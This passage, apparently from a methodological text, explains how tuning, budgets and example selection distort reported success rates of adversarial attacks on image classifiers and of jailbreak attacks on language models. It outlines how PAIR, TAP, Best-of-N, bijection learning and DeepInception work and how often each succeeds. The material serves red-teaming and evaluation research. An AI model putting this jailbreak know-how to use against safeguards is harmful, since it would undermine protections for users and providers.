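*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) examines the same problem in comparisons of neural networks and gives $m_5 = 1.163$ and $m_{10} = 1.539$. The value for 20 draws is about 1.87. The table shows the expected winning score when every setting has a true success rate of 50%.

| Settings tried | 50 inputs each | 500 inputs each |
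|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 53% |
| 10 | 61% | 53% |
| 20 | 63% | 54% |

The 13-point gain from trying 20 settings on 50 inputs is entirely due to chance. Using ten times as many inputs reduces it to about 4 points. Trying only five settings helps much less, because the best score is still 8 points too high.

Experimenters usually test all the settings on the same inputs, which weakens the effect. Suppose half of all inputs are easy and half are hard, and every setting succeeds on an easy input 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, so each still succeeds on 50% overall. A sample with many easy inputs raises all 20 scores together, so it doesn't help any one setting win. The scores differ only by the remaining variation, which has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so the expected winning score falls from 63% to 58%. Sharing the inputs doesn't make any single score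 more accurate, because an easy sample still makes all 20 scores too high, including the winner's.

### Separating the tuning set from the report set

Testing the top-scoring setting again on new inputs removes the selection bias. In the example, its expected score on a report set is 50%, because its luck on the old inputs doesn't carry over. This second test takes relatively little computation because it involves only one setting. Testing twenty settings on 50 inputs takes 1,000 attack runs. A report set of 500 inputs adds 500 more and gives a standard error of 2.2 points.

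The report set no longer gives an unbiased score if its results influence the choice of setting. Running three equally good finalists on 500 inputs each and publishing the best score introduces a bias of up to 1.9 points. Tuning further after a disappointing report score and testing again on the same inputs also introduces bias. A per-input attack may optimise on every image it is scored on, but it still needs a separate report set if the paper publishes the score of one setting chosen from several.

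Most sweeps include settings that really do differ. For this case, Bajgar and colleagues give the expected report score of the setting with the best tuning score as

$$\mu + \rho\,\sigma\, m_k,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the report scores across settings, and $\rho$ is the correlation between tuning and report scores. If $\rho$ is zero, choosing the best of a thousand settings is no better than choosing one at random. In some of their own experiments with neural networks, the correlation was almost zero.

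Suppose the true success rates of 20 settings vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each setting has its own tuning inputs.

| Tuning inputs per setting | Winner's expected tuning score | Winner's expected true rate | Expected true rate of the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.2% | 55.4% | 59.3% |
| 500 | 60.2% | 58.5% | 59.3% |

Tuning on 50 inputs brings a real gain of 5.4 points, but the gain measured on those same inputs is 16.2 points. Measuring the chosen setting on a separate report set corrects the published figure, but the setting is still about 4 points worse than the best one available, and only tuning on more inputs can improve the choice.

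For the same reason, a report score measures the chosen setting, not the best the attack could do. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that no unbiased estimator of the best true mean exists in general. As estimates of that mean, the highest tuning score tends to be too high, and the chosen setting's report score tends to be too low because the sweep may have picked the wrong setting. A paper that gives both scores lets readers see how much of the apparent gain remains in the report score.

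The tuning and test sets need to be random samples from the same pool. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a tuning set can mislead without random sampling. The paper compares two ways of choosing among 70 known jailbreak methods, using 9,036 requests for tuning and 1,239 for the final test. Nine other test requests were removed because they overlapped with the other sets, a check that any team should make. The first way runs all 70 methods on the first 129 tuning requests and keeps the most successful, which takes 9,030 attack runs. The second uses a bandit algorithm, which tries one method on each request and gradually favours those that have worked. It takes about the same number of runs but spreads them over the whole tuning set.

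For one model, Shukla and colleagues looked for an ordering of the tuning requests in which a poor method did best on the first 129, and found one easily. That method succeeded on 5.1% of the test requests, while the bandit algorithm, given the same ordering, succeeded on 67.2%.

They chose this ordering deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often small tuning sets mislead. In a random sample of 129 requests, a method with a true rate of 5% would almost never beat one with a rate of 67%, because the gap is more than 13 standard errors. But benchmark files often group inputs by topic or source, so an experimenter who takes the first hundred may unintentionally get an unrepresentative sample. Shuffling the inputs first prevents this. They also tested the bandit algorithms with random tuning sets of different sizes, and the algorithms' success rates generally rose as the sets grew.

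### Combining settings is a real gain

An attacker who can try several settings on each input doesn't have to choose a single best one. In the example with easy and hard inputs, if each setting succeeds or fails independently on a given input, running all 20 settings breaks almost every easy input and 88% of the hard ones. At least one setting therefore succeeds on about 94% of inputs, even though no single setting has a true success rate above 50%.

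The best setting's 58% is inflated by luck and would fall back to 50% on new inputs. The union's 94% would stay about the same, because the attacker would run all 20 settings on the new inputs too. This requires 20 times as many attack runs, and the attacker must be able to tell which attempt worked. An attacker who prints a single patch or can't query the target model has to commit to one setting, so the union would overstate the threat in those cases.

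Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that jailbreak papers report the union alongside a measure of how unusual the best setting is. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of settings tried, $\mathcal{P}$ the set of requests and $\mathcal{S}(v)$ the requests on which setting $v$ succeeds, they define the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) and Union Coverage (UC) as

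$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best success rate} - \text{mean success rate}}{\text{best success rate}}, \qquad \mathrm{UC} = \frac{\big|\bigcup_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \mathcal{S}(v)\big|}{|\mathcal{P}|}.$$

A VSM of zero means every setting scored the same, and a value near 1 means the best setting scored far above the average. Union Coverage is the union success defined earlier.

They tested two kinds of jailbreak on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and used a trained classifier to judge success. In PAIR, one language model repeatedly revises the request sent to another. Combining three prompt templates with one, two or three rounds of revision gave nine settings. Bijection learning encodes the request and uses examples to explain the encoding to the model. Combining six levels of encoding with six numbers of examples gave 36 settings.

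| Attack and target model | Best setting | Mean | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The union exceeds the best setting's success rate by 18 to 33 points in every row. A defender of Llama-3.1-8B who saw only the best result would expect 17 of the 100 requests to succeed, but 43 succeeded under at least one setting. Maple and colleagues accept that the best success rate is meaningful, since an attacker would use the best setting, but they object that it doesn't show whether other settings succeed on other requests.

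### What the mean and the union depend on

The VSM is less informative than it looks because the mean depends on which settings the experimenter lists. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the one-round and two-round settings are mostly the same attack with a smaller budget. Counting only the three-round settings raises the mean from 39.7% to 59.0% and lowers the VSM from 0.425 to 0.145. For bijection learning on the same model, the six settings at the best encoding level average 65.7%, which gives a VSM of 0.19. Including the other 30 settings, which average 6%, raises the VSM to 0.80. An experimenter could raise it further by adding more settings that nobody would use.

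Maple and colleagues ask for an explicit list of settings and a stated way of averaging over them, so readers can redo the calculation. But VSMs from papers with different lists can't be compared, which weakens the case for the measure as a common standard. The selection bias described above also inflates the VSM. If twenty equally good settings were each tested on their own 50 inputs, the expected best score would be 63% and the mean 50%, giving a VSM of about 0.21 when the true value is zero.

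Union Coverage changes less when the list contains useless settings, because they add no successes. On Mistral-7B, the best encoding level alone covers 95% of requests, and the other 30 settings add only five requests. The union is flawed because it compares one attempt with many.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how often repeated attempts succeed without a jailbreak. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 and collected 100 answers to each. The success rate was 0% with one answer per request, but with 100 answers, a language model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests. They had not validated the judge independently, but their own informal reading gave a similar figure of about 42%. Repetition alone can therefore produce a high success rate when one successful attempt per request is enough.

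Maple and colleagues limited PAIR to a single stream of attempts so that repeated sampling wouldn't affect the comparison between settings. Taking the union over templates reintroduces repeated sampling. With one round on Mistral-7B, the three templates succeed on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and their union is 48%. Three independent attempts at those rates would succeed on 49%. The templates may be suited to different requests, as Maple and colleagues believe, but three runs of the best template might have succeeded on as many. Running the best setting as many times as there are settings in the union would show whether the gain comes from the different templates or from repeated sampling.

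More attempts also give the judge more chances to accept a failed response by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, independently each time. If 50 attempts on an input all failed, this judge would still have a 39.5% chance of accepting at least one. With 36 settings, the chance would be 30%, which could explain much of the 43% union on Llama-3.1-8B.

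The detailed results make an error that large unlikely. On that model, 24 of the 36 settings scored 0%, so the judge accepted none of 2,400 responses. It may make more mistakes on responses from the other 12 settings, which are probably more coherent. An error rate of 1% on those alone would wrongly count about 11% of unbroken requests as broken. Checking the successes by hand, especially those found by only one setting, would show how large the error is. This problem mostly affects attacks whose success is a matter of interpretation, because identifying an image classifier's wrong label needs no such judge.

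### The expected best result after a given number of settings

A paper that reports only its best setting also hides how much tuning that result took. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of settings tried. If an experimenter has tested $B$ randomly drawn settings, with scores sorted from lowest to highest as $v_1, \dots, v_B$, the estimate for a smaller search of $n$ settings is

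$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right].$$

The bracketed term is the probability that $v_i$ is the highest of $n$ scores drawn with replacement from the list. For four settings with scores of 20%, 40%, 50% and 70%, the estimate is 45% if one setting is tried and 55% if two are. The calculation needs no extra attack runs.

Which method scores higher can depend on how many settings are tried. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for a simple text classifier (logistic regression) and a neural network. The simple classifier had the higher expected best score with fewer than 10 settings, and the neural network did better with more. These were ordinary classifiers, but an attack with many hyperparameters could likewise score below a simpler one after a short search and above it after a long one.

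Other researchers soon found problems with the estimate. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) restated the derivation because one of the original equations contained inaccuracies. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average for any search of more than one setting, because it can draw the same setting twice. They proposed averaging over all groups of different settings instead. In the example above, averaging over the six possible pairs gives 58.3% rather than 55%. They also found that 95% confidence intervals computed in the usual way, by resampling the scores, contained the true value only about 70% of the time for a search of 20 settings.

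The original team defended its formula in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021), which showed that the unbiased version varies more from one search to the next. In their simulations, the original formula had the smallest average squared error, and using the unbiased version to compare two text classifiers led to the wrong choice more often. The two corrections don't conflict, because an estimate can be right on average and still be unreliable in a single experiment.

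Neither formula shows whether the search was large enough to trust. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 settings each from the same pair of searches. One sample suggested that the more complex model eventually outperforms the simpler one, and the other suggested that it never does. They derived the first valid confidence bands for these curves, and in both cases the bands are too wide to settle the question. They also recommend the median best score over the mean. The median best score of $k$ random settings is the $0.5^{1/k}$ quantile of all scores, so for ten settings it is roughly the 93rd percentile.

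To compute these bands at 80% confidence, Lourie and colleagues needed about 6.25 random settings for each point on the curve, so 50 settings are enough for a curve that covers searches of up to eight settings. The settings must also be drawn independently at random, which rules out grids, manual tuning and Bayesian searches. The exact bands assume a continuous score, but a success rate on 50 inputs can take only 51 values, so an attack paper would have to use the wider bands that Lourie and colleagues provide for such cases.

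An expected-best curve for an attack can also rise when tuning gains nothing. If 20 settings all have a true score of 50% and the experimenter tests each on 50 inputs, the curve climbs from 50% towards 63%. Confidence bands don't correct this, because they account for the random choice of settings but not of inputs. Bajgar and colleagues' version avoids the problem by sorting the settings by tuning score and then applying the expected-best weights to their scores on the report set. For equally good settings, the expected curve then stays flat at 50%. This method requires running every setting on the report set, which is acceptable as long as only the tuning scores determine the order.

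The curve also depends on the range from which the experimenter draws settings. If that range includes only learning rates already known to work, the attack will seem to need almost no tuning, so the paper has to report the range alongside the curve.

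## Comparing attacks with equal tuning and equal budgets

A separate report set keeps a lucky score from deciding a comparison, but it doesn't correct for unequal tuning. If a team tries 20 settings of its new attack on 50 inputs, as in the earlier example, but leaves an equally good rival at a default no better than the average setting, the new attack will lead by about 5 points on a report set of any size. Other teams that repeat the experiment will find the same lead.

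The rival's defaults may have been sensible when someone chose them, for a different model, perturbation limit or run length.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. Try the same number of settings for each attack, on the same tuning inputs and with the same run length. Publish the range searched for each hyperparameter.
2. Choose a unit for the attack budget, such as passes through the model, and count it outside the attack's own code, including restarts and internal searches.
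3. Run the chosen settings on the same report inputs, under the same perturbation limit and with the same test of success.
4. Plot the success rate against the attack budget instead of reporting a single point.

Trying the same number of settings for every attack favours attacks with few hyperparameters. Seven values cover a reasonable range of learning rates, but trying seven values for each of three hyperparameters takes 343 settings in a full grid. This advantage is arguably fair, since anyone who uses an attack has to tune it too. The expected-best curves from the previous section show how the comparison changes with the amount of tuning.

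If an attack simply keeps making attempts, one long run provides all the data for a plot of success rate against budget. The experimenter records when the attack first succeeds on each input, then counts the successes within each budget. This doesn't work for attacks such as Auto-PGD, whose step sizes depend on the planned length of the run. These attacks need a separate run for each budget, and possibly separate tuning.

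### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues enforce an equal attack budget in AttackBench by wrapping the model in code that counts forward passes, which compute the model's answer, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. Each attack gets 2,000 passes per image in total, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. When the passes run out, the wrapper stops the attack and returns the best adversarial image found, whereas many libraries return the last one. Attacks that work at a fixed perturbation limit, such as Auto-PGD, must also search for the smallest limit at which they succeed, within the same 2,000 passes.

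The benchmark scores each attack by its optimality, which measures how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks combined:

1. For each image, take the smallest successful change that any attack found. Together, these changes define a reference attack, $a^*$.
2. Find $\varepsilon_0$, the smallest perturbation limit at which the reference attack reduces the model's robust accuracy to zero.
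3. For each attack $a$, compute the area under its curve of robust accuracy up to that limit. A smaller area means a stronger attack:

$$A_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

4. Compare the area that the attack removes with the area that the reference removes, where $\rho(0)$ is the model's ordinary accuracy:

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{a^*}}.$$

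5. Average this score over all the models.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 4 and the reference area is 2.5. If an attack finds changes of 1, 3 and 3 and fails on the last image, its area is 2.75 and its optimality is $1.25/1.5$, or 83%. Only the second image lowers the score, because the attack found a change of 3 where 2 was enough. Failing on the hardest image does not lower it, because the reference succeeds there only at $\varepsilon_0$. Readers therefore also need the success rate, which AttackBench reports.

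Optimality also depends on which attacks are in the benchmark. If all of them are weak against a model, the best can still score close to 100%, and adding a stronger attack will lower the existing scores.

The table gives the two highest scores on CIFAR-10, averaged over five models, for four ways of measuring the change.

| Measure of the change | Highest optimality | Second highest |
|---|---|---|
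| Number of values changed | σ-zero, 98.4% | Fast minimum-norm attack, 85.3% |
| Sum of absolute changes | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 90.9% |
| Euclidean distance | DDN, 92.9% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% |
| Largest change to any value | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Auto-PGD, 97.5% |

No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks still finds smaller changes than any single attack does. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, which supports the case for shrinking steps. Two of the winners come from members of the benchmark's own team. Cinà led the work on σ-zero, and Rony led the work on DDN. These two attacks' default settings may suit this kind of test unusually well, although others can check this using the shared limit and public code.

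AttackBench ran almost every attack with default hyperparameters, so it equalises the attack budget but not the tuning. Differences in defaults can greatly affect the scores. When the change was measured by the sum of absolute changes, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART makes five random starts by default instead of one. Under the pass limit, the extra starts used up the budget before the attack could try smaller perturbation limits. Setting ART to one start would probably have removed most of the gap.

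The original Auto-PGD code can be a worse choice than a version from another library. On ImageNet, the original scored 36.2% for Euclidean distance and 39.1% for the largest change to any value, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used cross-entropy by default, and AdvLib used DLR, the loss that ignores the scale of the model's scores. If a paper names only "Auto-PGD" as its comparison, readers can't tell which of these implementations it used.

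### Transfer attacks with stronger baselines

Comparisons of transfer attacks can also be misleading when a new method includes an extra technique that the other methods could have used. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested more than 30 methods in a benchmark called TA-Bench. They measured how accurately other models classified the attacked images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

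One of the methods, variance tuning, computes gradients on 20 noisy copies of the image at each step, while an ordinary attack computes one gradient. Li and colleagues gave a simple attack the same kind of noise and the same number of gradient computations, and it beat variance tuning. Similar baselines also beat two other methods, IR and TAIG. So most of the benefit in these papers probably came from averaging over altered images, which any attack can do, rather than from the mechanisms they proposed.

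Most papers had added their new component to a basic signed-gradient attack. Li and colleagues also tested whether the improvements remain with a stronger attack, which they built by combining random image changes with momentum. The table shows the average accuracy of the attacked models over ten choices of surrogate.

| Component added | Basic attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.58% | 42.42% |
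| NAA | 72.65% | 42.60% |
| ILA++ | 79.85% | 41.50% |
| FIA | 80.07% | 54.14% |

NAA lowers accuracy by almost 19 points when added to the basic attack but makes no useful difference to the stronger one. FIA improves the basic attack by 11.5 points and weakens the stronger one by 11.7. All three components target features inside the network. A researcher who tested them only on the basic attack would recommend them all.

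Li and colleagues tuned the added methods on 500 images held out from the final test. The models they used for tuning also appeared in the main results, but the team repeated the test on 15 other models and reached nearly the same conclusions. They kept the default settings for the parts of the stronger attack because tuning every combination would have taken too much computation. The stronger attack's results may therefore understate what a simple attack can do.

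Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under shared settings. They ran untargeted attacks for 10 steps and targeted ones for 300, in line with the finding that targeted attacks need more steps to transfer. VMI-FGSM, which combines variance tuning with momentum, averaged a success rate of 52.7% over eight networks, including the surrogate, and five defences. Two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, did worse, at 36.3% and 39.9%. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that earlier papers made unfair comparisons.

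However, their own comparison equalises the number of steps but not the amount of computation. With 20 noisy copies per step, VMI-FGSM computes about 200 gradients in 10 steps, while an attack with one gradient per step computes 10. Some of its lead probably comes from the extra computation. MI-FGSM, which adds only momentum and also computes one gradient per step, is a more informative baseline. It scored 38.3%, so one of the two later attacks did slightly better than this much older method and the other did slightly worse.

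### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

Recent results on language models show that the ranking of two attacks can depend on the size of the budget, even when both get the same budget. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 jailbreak methods by the number of responses they request from the target model. Two of these were TAP, which uses a second language model to propose and prune candidate prompts, and Best-of-N, which submits random variants of the request until one works. After 5 target calls, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of 200 requests to Llama-3.1-8B and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%.

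TAP's early lead is clear, because it is more than three times the standard error of the difference if the two results are treated as separate samples. Best-of-N's later lead of 4.5 points is less certain, with a standard error of about 2.4. Which attack led at 100 calls also depended on the target model. Best-of-N was ahead on three of the five models, by at least 34 points on two of them, but on GPT-4o it scored 54.5% against TAP's 85.0%.

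Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal with 50 requests to the model Vicuna. They compared DeepInception, which puts the request into a fictional scenario, with an attack that rewrites the request over several rounds.

| Protocol | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32%, one response | 64%, five searches of up to five rounds |
| Revised | 66%, five responses | 16%, one search of up to five rounds |

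Rewriting went from a 32-point lead to a 50-point deficit. Nguyen and colleagues warn that they changed both the number of responses and the number of separate searches for rewriting. A single search gives the attack fewer starting points, and each later revision depends on the earlier ones. Five one-round searches would also produce five responses, and might do better or worse. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment, so they don't claim the same gap would appear again.

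The only change to DeepInception was that it got more attempts. If every request had the same 32% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed for 85% of requests. The observed rate was lower, at 66%, as one would expect if some requests are much harder than others. With up to five responses, DeepInception did about as well as rewriting did with up to 25, which suggests that much of rewriting's original lead came from getting more responses.

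### The performance envelope

When two attacks' curves of success against budget cross, the budget chosen for the comparison determines which attack looks stronger. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to score the whole curve. They split known attacks into components, such as the loss and the optimiser, and recombined these into hundreds of new attacks. For each attack, they plotted the model's accuracy against a budget that included both the amount of computation and the size of the change to the input.

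The performance envelope joins the lowest model accuracies that any of the attacks reached at each budget. Different attacks may set the lowest accuracy at different budgets, so the envelope represents a theoretical best attack, called the Pareto Ensemble Attack. The area between an attack's curve and the envelope measures how far that attack falls short of this theoretical best across all budgets. The ranking of attacks depended strongly on the type of data, the model's robustness and the threat model.

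For TAP and Best-of-N on Llama-3.1-8B, the success envelope is 60.5% at 5 calls and 96.0% at 100. TAP is on the envelope at 5 calls and 4.5 points below it at 100. Best-of-N is 17 points below it at 5 calls and on it at 100. The area still depends on the range of budgets and the scale of the axis. On an evenly spaced axis, budgets from 51 to 100 calls count for about half of the total, while a logarithmic axis gives more weight to the first few calls. Experimenters should therefore choose the range and scale before seeing the results.

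The envelope is easier to reach than the reference attack in AttackBench. Suppose two attacks each break a different half of the images at some budget. The envelope is then at 50% accuracy, because neither attack does better alone, but the AttackBench reference is at zero, because it takes the best result for each image. An attack's distance from the envelope measures how far it falls short of the best single attack, and its distance from the reference measures how far it falls short of running all the attacks.

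### What "equal" should mean

All of these comparisons depend on the unit of the budget. He and colleagues argue for measuring it in calls to the target model when the attacker has no access to the model's weights. Every such attack has to query the target, and an outside observer can count the queries. Providers of commercial models also limit queries and may suspend accounts that send too many harmful ones.

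However, some attacks make fewer target calls by relying on a second model. ReNeLLM, which uses a second model to rewrite requests, broke 98.7% of requests on average and needed only 3.9 target calls for each, but it may call the second model up to ten times before calling the target once. In another test by He and colleagues, with at most 20 target calls per request, TAP averaged about 50 calls to the second model and ReNeLLM about 19, while Best-of-N made none. He and colleagues report these calls separately, and no attack that used a second model made the fewest calls of both kinds. The paper also proposes an attack designed to reduce both kinds of call, so its choice of measures suits its own method, though its reasons for counting target calls don't depend on that.

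Others prefer to measure budgets by total computation. He and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, by Ehghaghi and colleagues and by Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, that add up the arithmetic operations of the target, the attacker's model and the judge. The total can be used to compare very different attacks, including those that use gradients. He and colleagues object that nobody outside the provider can measure the operations of a closed model, and that equal computation can involve very different numbers of calls to the target. Nguyen and colleagues want matched response budgets but note that these don't equalise computation, and they advise against combining all measures of resource use into a single score.

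Counting passes through the model, as Cinà and colleagues do, works well for image classifiers whose weights are available. But attacks with the same pass limit can still differ in running time. On ImageNet, when the size of the change to an image was measured as the sum of absolute changes, Auto-PGD scored slightly higher than PDPGD (98.0% against 97.3%) but took more than three times as long.

For trained attacks, the experimenter must also decide how to count training toward the computation budget. The best image-generating network that Li and colleagues tested left the attacked models with 52.91% accuracy, compared with 31.14% for their strong per-input attack. But a trained generator needs only one pass to alter a new image, while the per-input attack needs 100 steps. If training is counted, which attack uses less computation depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter.

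Researcher effort is the hardest part of an attack's budget to measure. In the comparison by He and colleagues, CodeAttack, a set of eight hand-written templates, succeeded on 90.7% of requests on average, while TAP reached 70.3% with up to 100 target calls. Someone had to write and refine those templates, and He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out this work. Researchers can at least report how many templates, losses and settings they tried, including those they discarded.

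The main unit for the budget should depend on the threat model. Queries to the target model matter most when the attacker faces a commercial service that limits them, while computation matters more when a defender tests its own model on its own machines. A paper should report the other measures too, because a reader with a different limit may prefer a different attack.

### Published settings or full tuning

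A benchmark with many attacks can't easily tune them all. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to turn papers into working code for 30 jailbreak attacks. They first ran each attack with the settings in its paper. The reproduced success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points and largely cancelled out in the average, but the typical difference in either direction was 5.7 points.

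The best argument for using published settings is that they let us check the code against the paper's original result. If the code reproduces that result, the benchmark is probably testing the attack that the paper described. Using published settings also gives the benchmark's builders no chance to tune their favourite attacks. The check can also expose details missing from the paper. For five attacks, code that agents wrote from the paper alone averaged 66.5% success, compared with 86.3% when they could also read the original code. The papers had reported 77.0%.

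The procedure isn't neutral, though, because Fang and colleagues ran an extra round of repairs when a reproduction fell more than 10 points below the published figure but had no similar rule for reproductions that scored too high. The largest excess over a published figure was 20 points. They attribute it partly to stronger retries, so a larger attack budget may explain part of it.

Published settings are also less suitable for ranking attacks. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and the same judge, but kept each attack's own parameters and budget. They had matched 28 of the attacks to results on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's responses averaged 71.5%, and those that draw many random candidates averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order was reversed, with the first group averaging 26.8% and the second 50.9%. Their experiment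 can't show whether the newer model is less vulnerable to attacks that use feedback, as Fang and colleagues suggest, or whether those attacks need different settings for it.

Tuning would help to separate them, but trying 20 settings for each of 30 attacks on ten models takes 6,000 tuning runs, compared with 300 runs at one setting each. A paper that proposes one attack needs far fewer. Its team can first run each main rival at its published settings to check the code, then tune it with the same budget as the new attack and use the tuned result in the comparison. If even that takes too much compute, running every attack at its defaults is fair only if the new attack's defaults also come from other models and other inputs. Otherwise, the new attack's defaults are settings the team has already tuned on the test.

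## How selected examples mislead

Equal tuning and equal budgets make success rates comparable, but they don't control how experimenters pick the examples that a paper prints beside those rates, such as a photograph with its wrong label or a harmful answer from a language model. How much an example proves depends on how the experimenter picked it.

### What four successes prove

Take a figure with four images, all of which fool the model. If the experimenter fixed the images in advance and the attack works on 10% of inputs, all four succeed with probability $0.1^4$, or once in 10,000 times. An experimenter who tries 100 images and then looks for four successes to print will almost always find them:

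$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{100}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{100-k} \approx 0.99.$$

| True success rate | Four images fixed in advance all succeed | At least four successes among 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 million | 2% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 50% | 6% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 66% | almost 100% |

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the figure is with a good attack than with a bad one. Four successes on four images chosen in advance are about 6,600 times as probable with an attack that succeeds 90% of the time as with one that succeeds 10% of the time. Four successes picked from 100 attempts are only 1.008 times as probable, so the figure barely helps a reader tell the two attacks apart. It is evidence against a 1% success rate, but only if the reader knows that the experimenter stopped at 100 images. With 1,000 images, an attack with a 1% success rate would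 also produce at least four successes 99% of the time.

Four images are a small sample, even when researchers fix them in advance. An attack with a success rate below 47% would break all four less than 5% of the time, so four successes are fair evidence that the attack isn't weak. But that result is only about five times as likely with a 90% success rate as with a 60% one. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time also fails on at least one of four fixed images about a third of the time, so researchers who fix their examples have to be willing to publish a failure.

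Side-by-side figures that show a new attack succeeding where a rival fails are just as easy to fill. Suppose each attack works on half of all images, independently of the other. Out of 100 images, only the new attack will work on about 25, and only the rival will work on about another 25. An experimenter who needs four examples for the figure can take them all from the first group.

### Where selection enters

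An experimenter can choose the source image, most obviously, but also the target class, the random seed or the training run. In data poisoning, where the attacker alters the training data, the experimenter can also choose which test image the model should get wrong. With a printed patch, they can choose the camera angle, distance and lighting. They can also crop a photograph or cut off a model's answer after the first few lines.

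Fixing only one of these choices may not help much. Suppose an experimenter fixes four images but tries five target classes and four random seeds on each, which makes 20 attempts per image. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working and the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds on a given image 88% of the time and on all four images 60% of the time, compared with 0.01% for all four when every choice is fixed. Real attempts on the same image tend to succeed or fail together, so the actual gain is smaller, but the printed example is still the best of many attempts, much like a tuned success rate.

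### How much source images differ

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues measured how much the choice of source images affects the success of transfer attacks. They kept the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks all classified correctly, about 38% of the set. They attacked each image using each network as the surrogate, then checked whether the altered image also fooled the other six. They then drew 1,000 of the images at random, a common sample size in such papers, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. According to their main text, the transfer success rate differed by up to 12.5 percentage points from one draw to another.

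Ordinary sampling error can explain most of that range. At a success rate near 50%, a sample of 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the highest and lowest of 10,000 draws will typically be about 7.7 standard errors apart. That gives a range of about 12 points, even if nobody could tell beforehand which images were easy. Some of the detailed results varied more than this. For images made on AlexNet and tested on SqueezeNet, the success rate of projected gradient descent ranged from 41.2% to 54.8%, or 13.6 points, and a few other ranges were up to about 4 points wider than sampling error should produce, for no obvious reason. But most researchers draw only one sample, and two teams that each drew 1,000 images at random would usually get rates within about 4 points of each other.

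A test without attacks gives better evidence that images differ. Ozbulak and colleagues added random noise to images or changed their contrast, within the same perturbation limit as the attacks. These changes altered at least one network's prediction for 9,615 of the images. Adversarial images made from these fragile images transferred far more often than those made from the other 9,410. The limit was large (38/255), so a stricter test would probably find a smaller share of fragile images. Still, when a paper shows a successful attack on a fragile image, the attack itself may have contributed little. Readers could check this if the paper also showed the same image with random noise of the same size.

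The network's confidence also helps identify easy images. The paper divides the probability of the second most likely class by that of the most likely, so a ratio near 1 means the two probabilities were nearly equal. For projected gradient descent, this ratio correlated at 0.58 with the number of network pairs between which the attack transferred. The table gives average transfer success for the tenth of images with the lowest ratios, all images, and the tenth with the highest.

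| Surrogate and tested network | Most decided tenth | All images | Least decided tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, tested on AlexNet | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% |
| AlexNet, tested on SqueezeNet | 5.6% | 47.8% | 94.0% |
| DenseNet-121, tested on VGG-16 | 5.4% | 33.6% | 75.4% |
| ViT-B, tested on ViT-L | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% |
| ViT-L, tested on ViT-B | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% |

Every network classified all of these images correctly before the attack, so the usual rule of attacking only correctly classified images doesn't prevent this kind of selection. In the first row, an experimenter could get a success rate of either 2% or 88% from the same attack, with hundreds of images supporting each figure.

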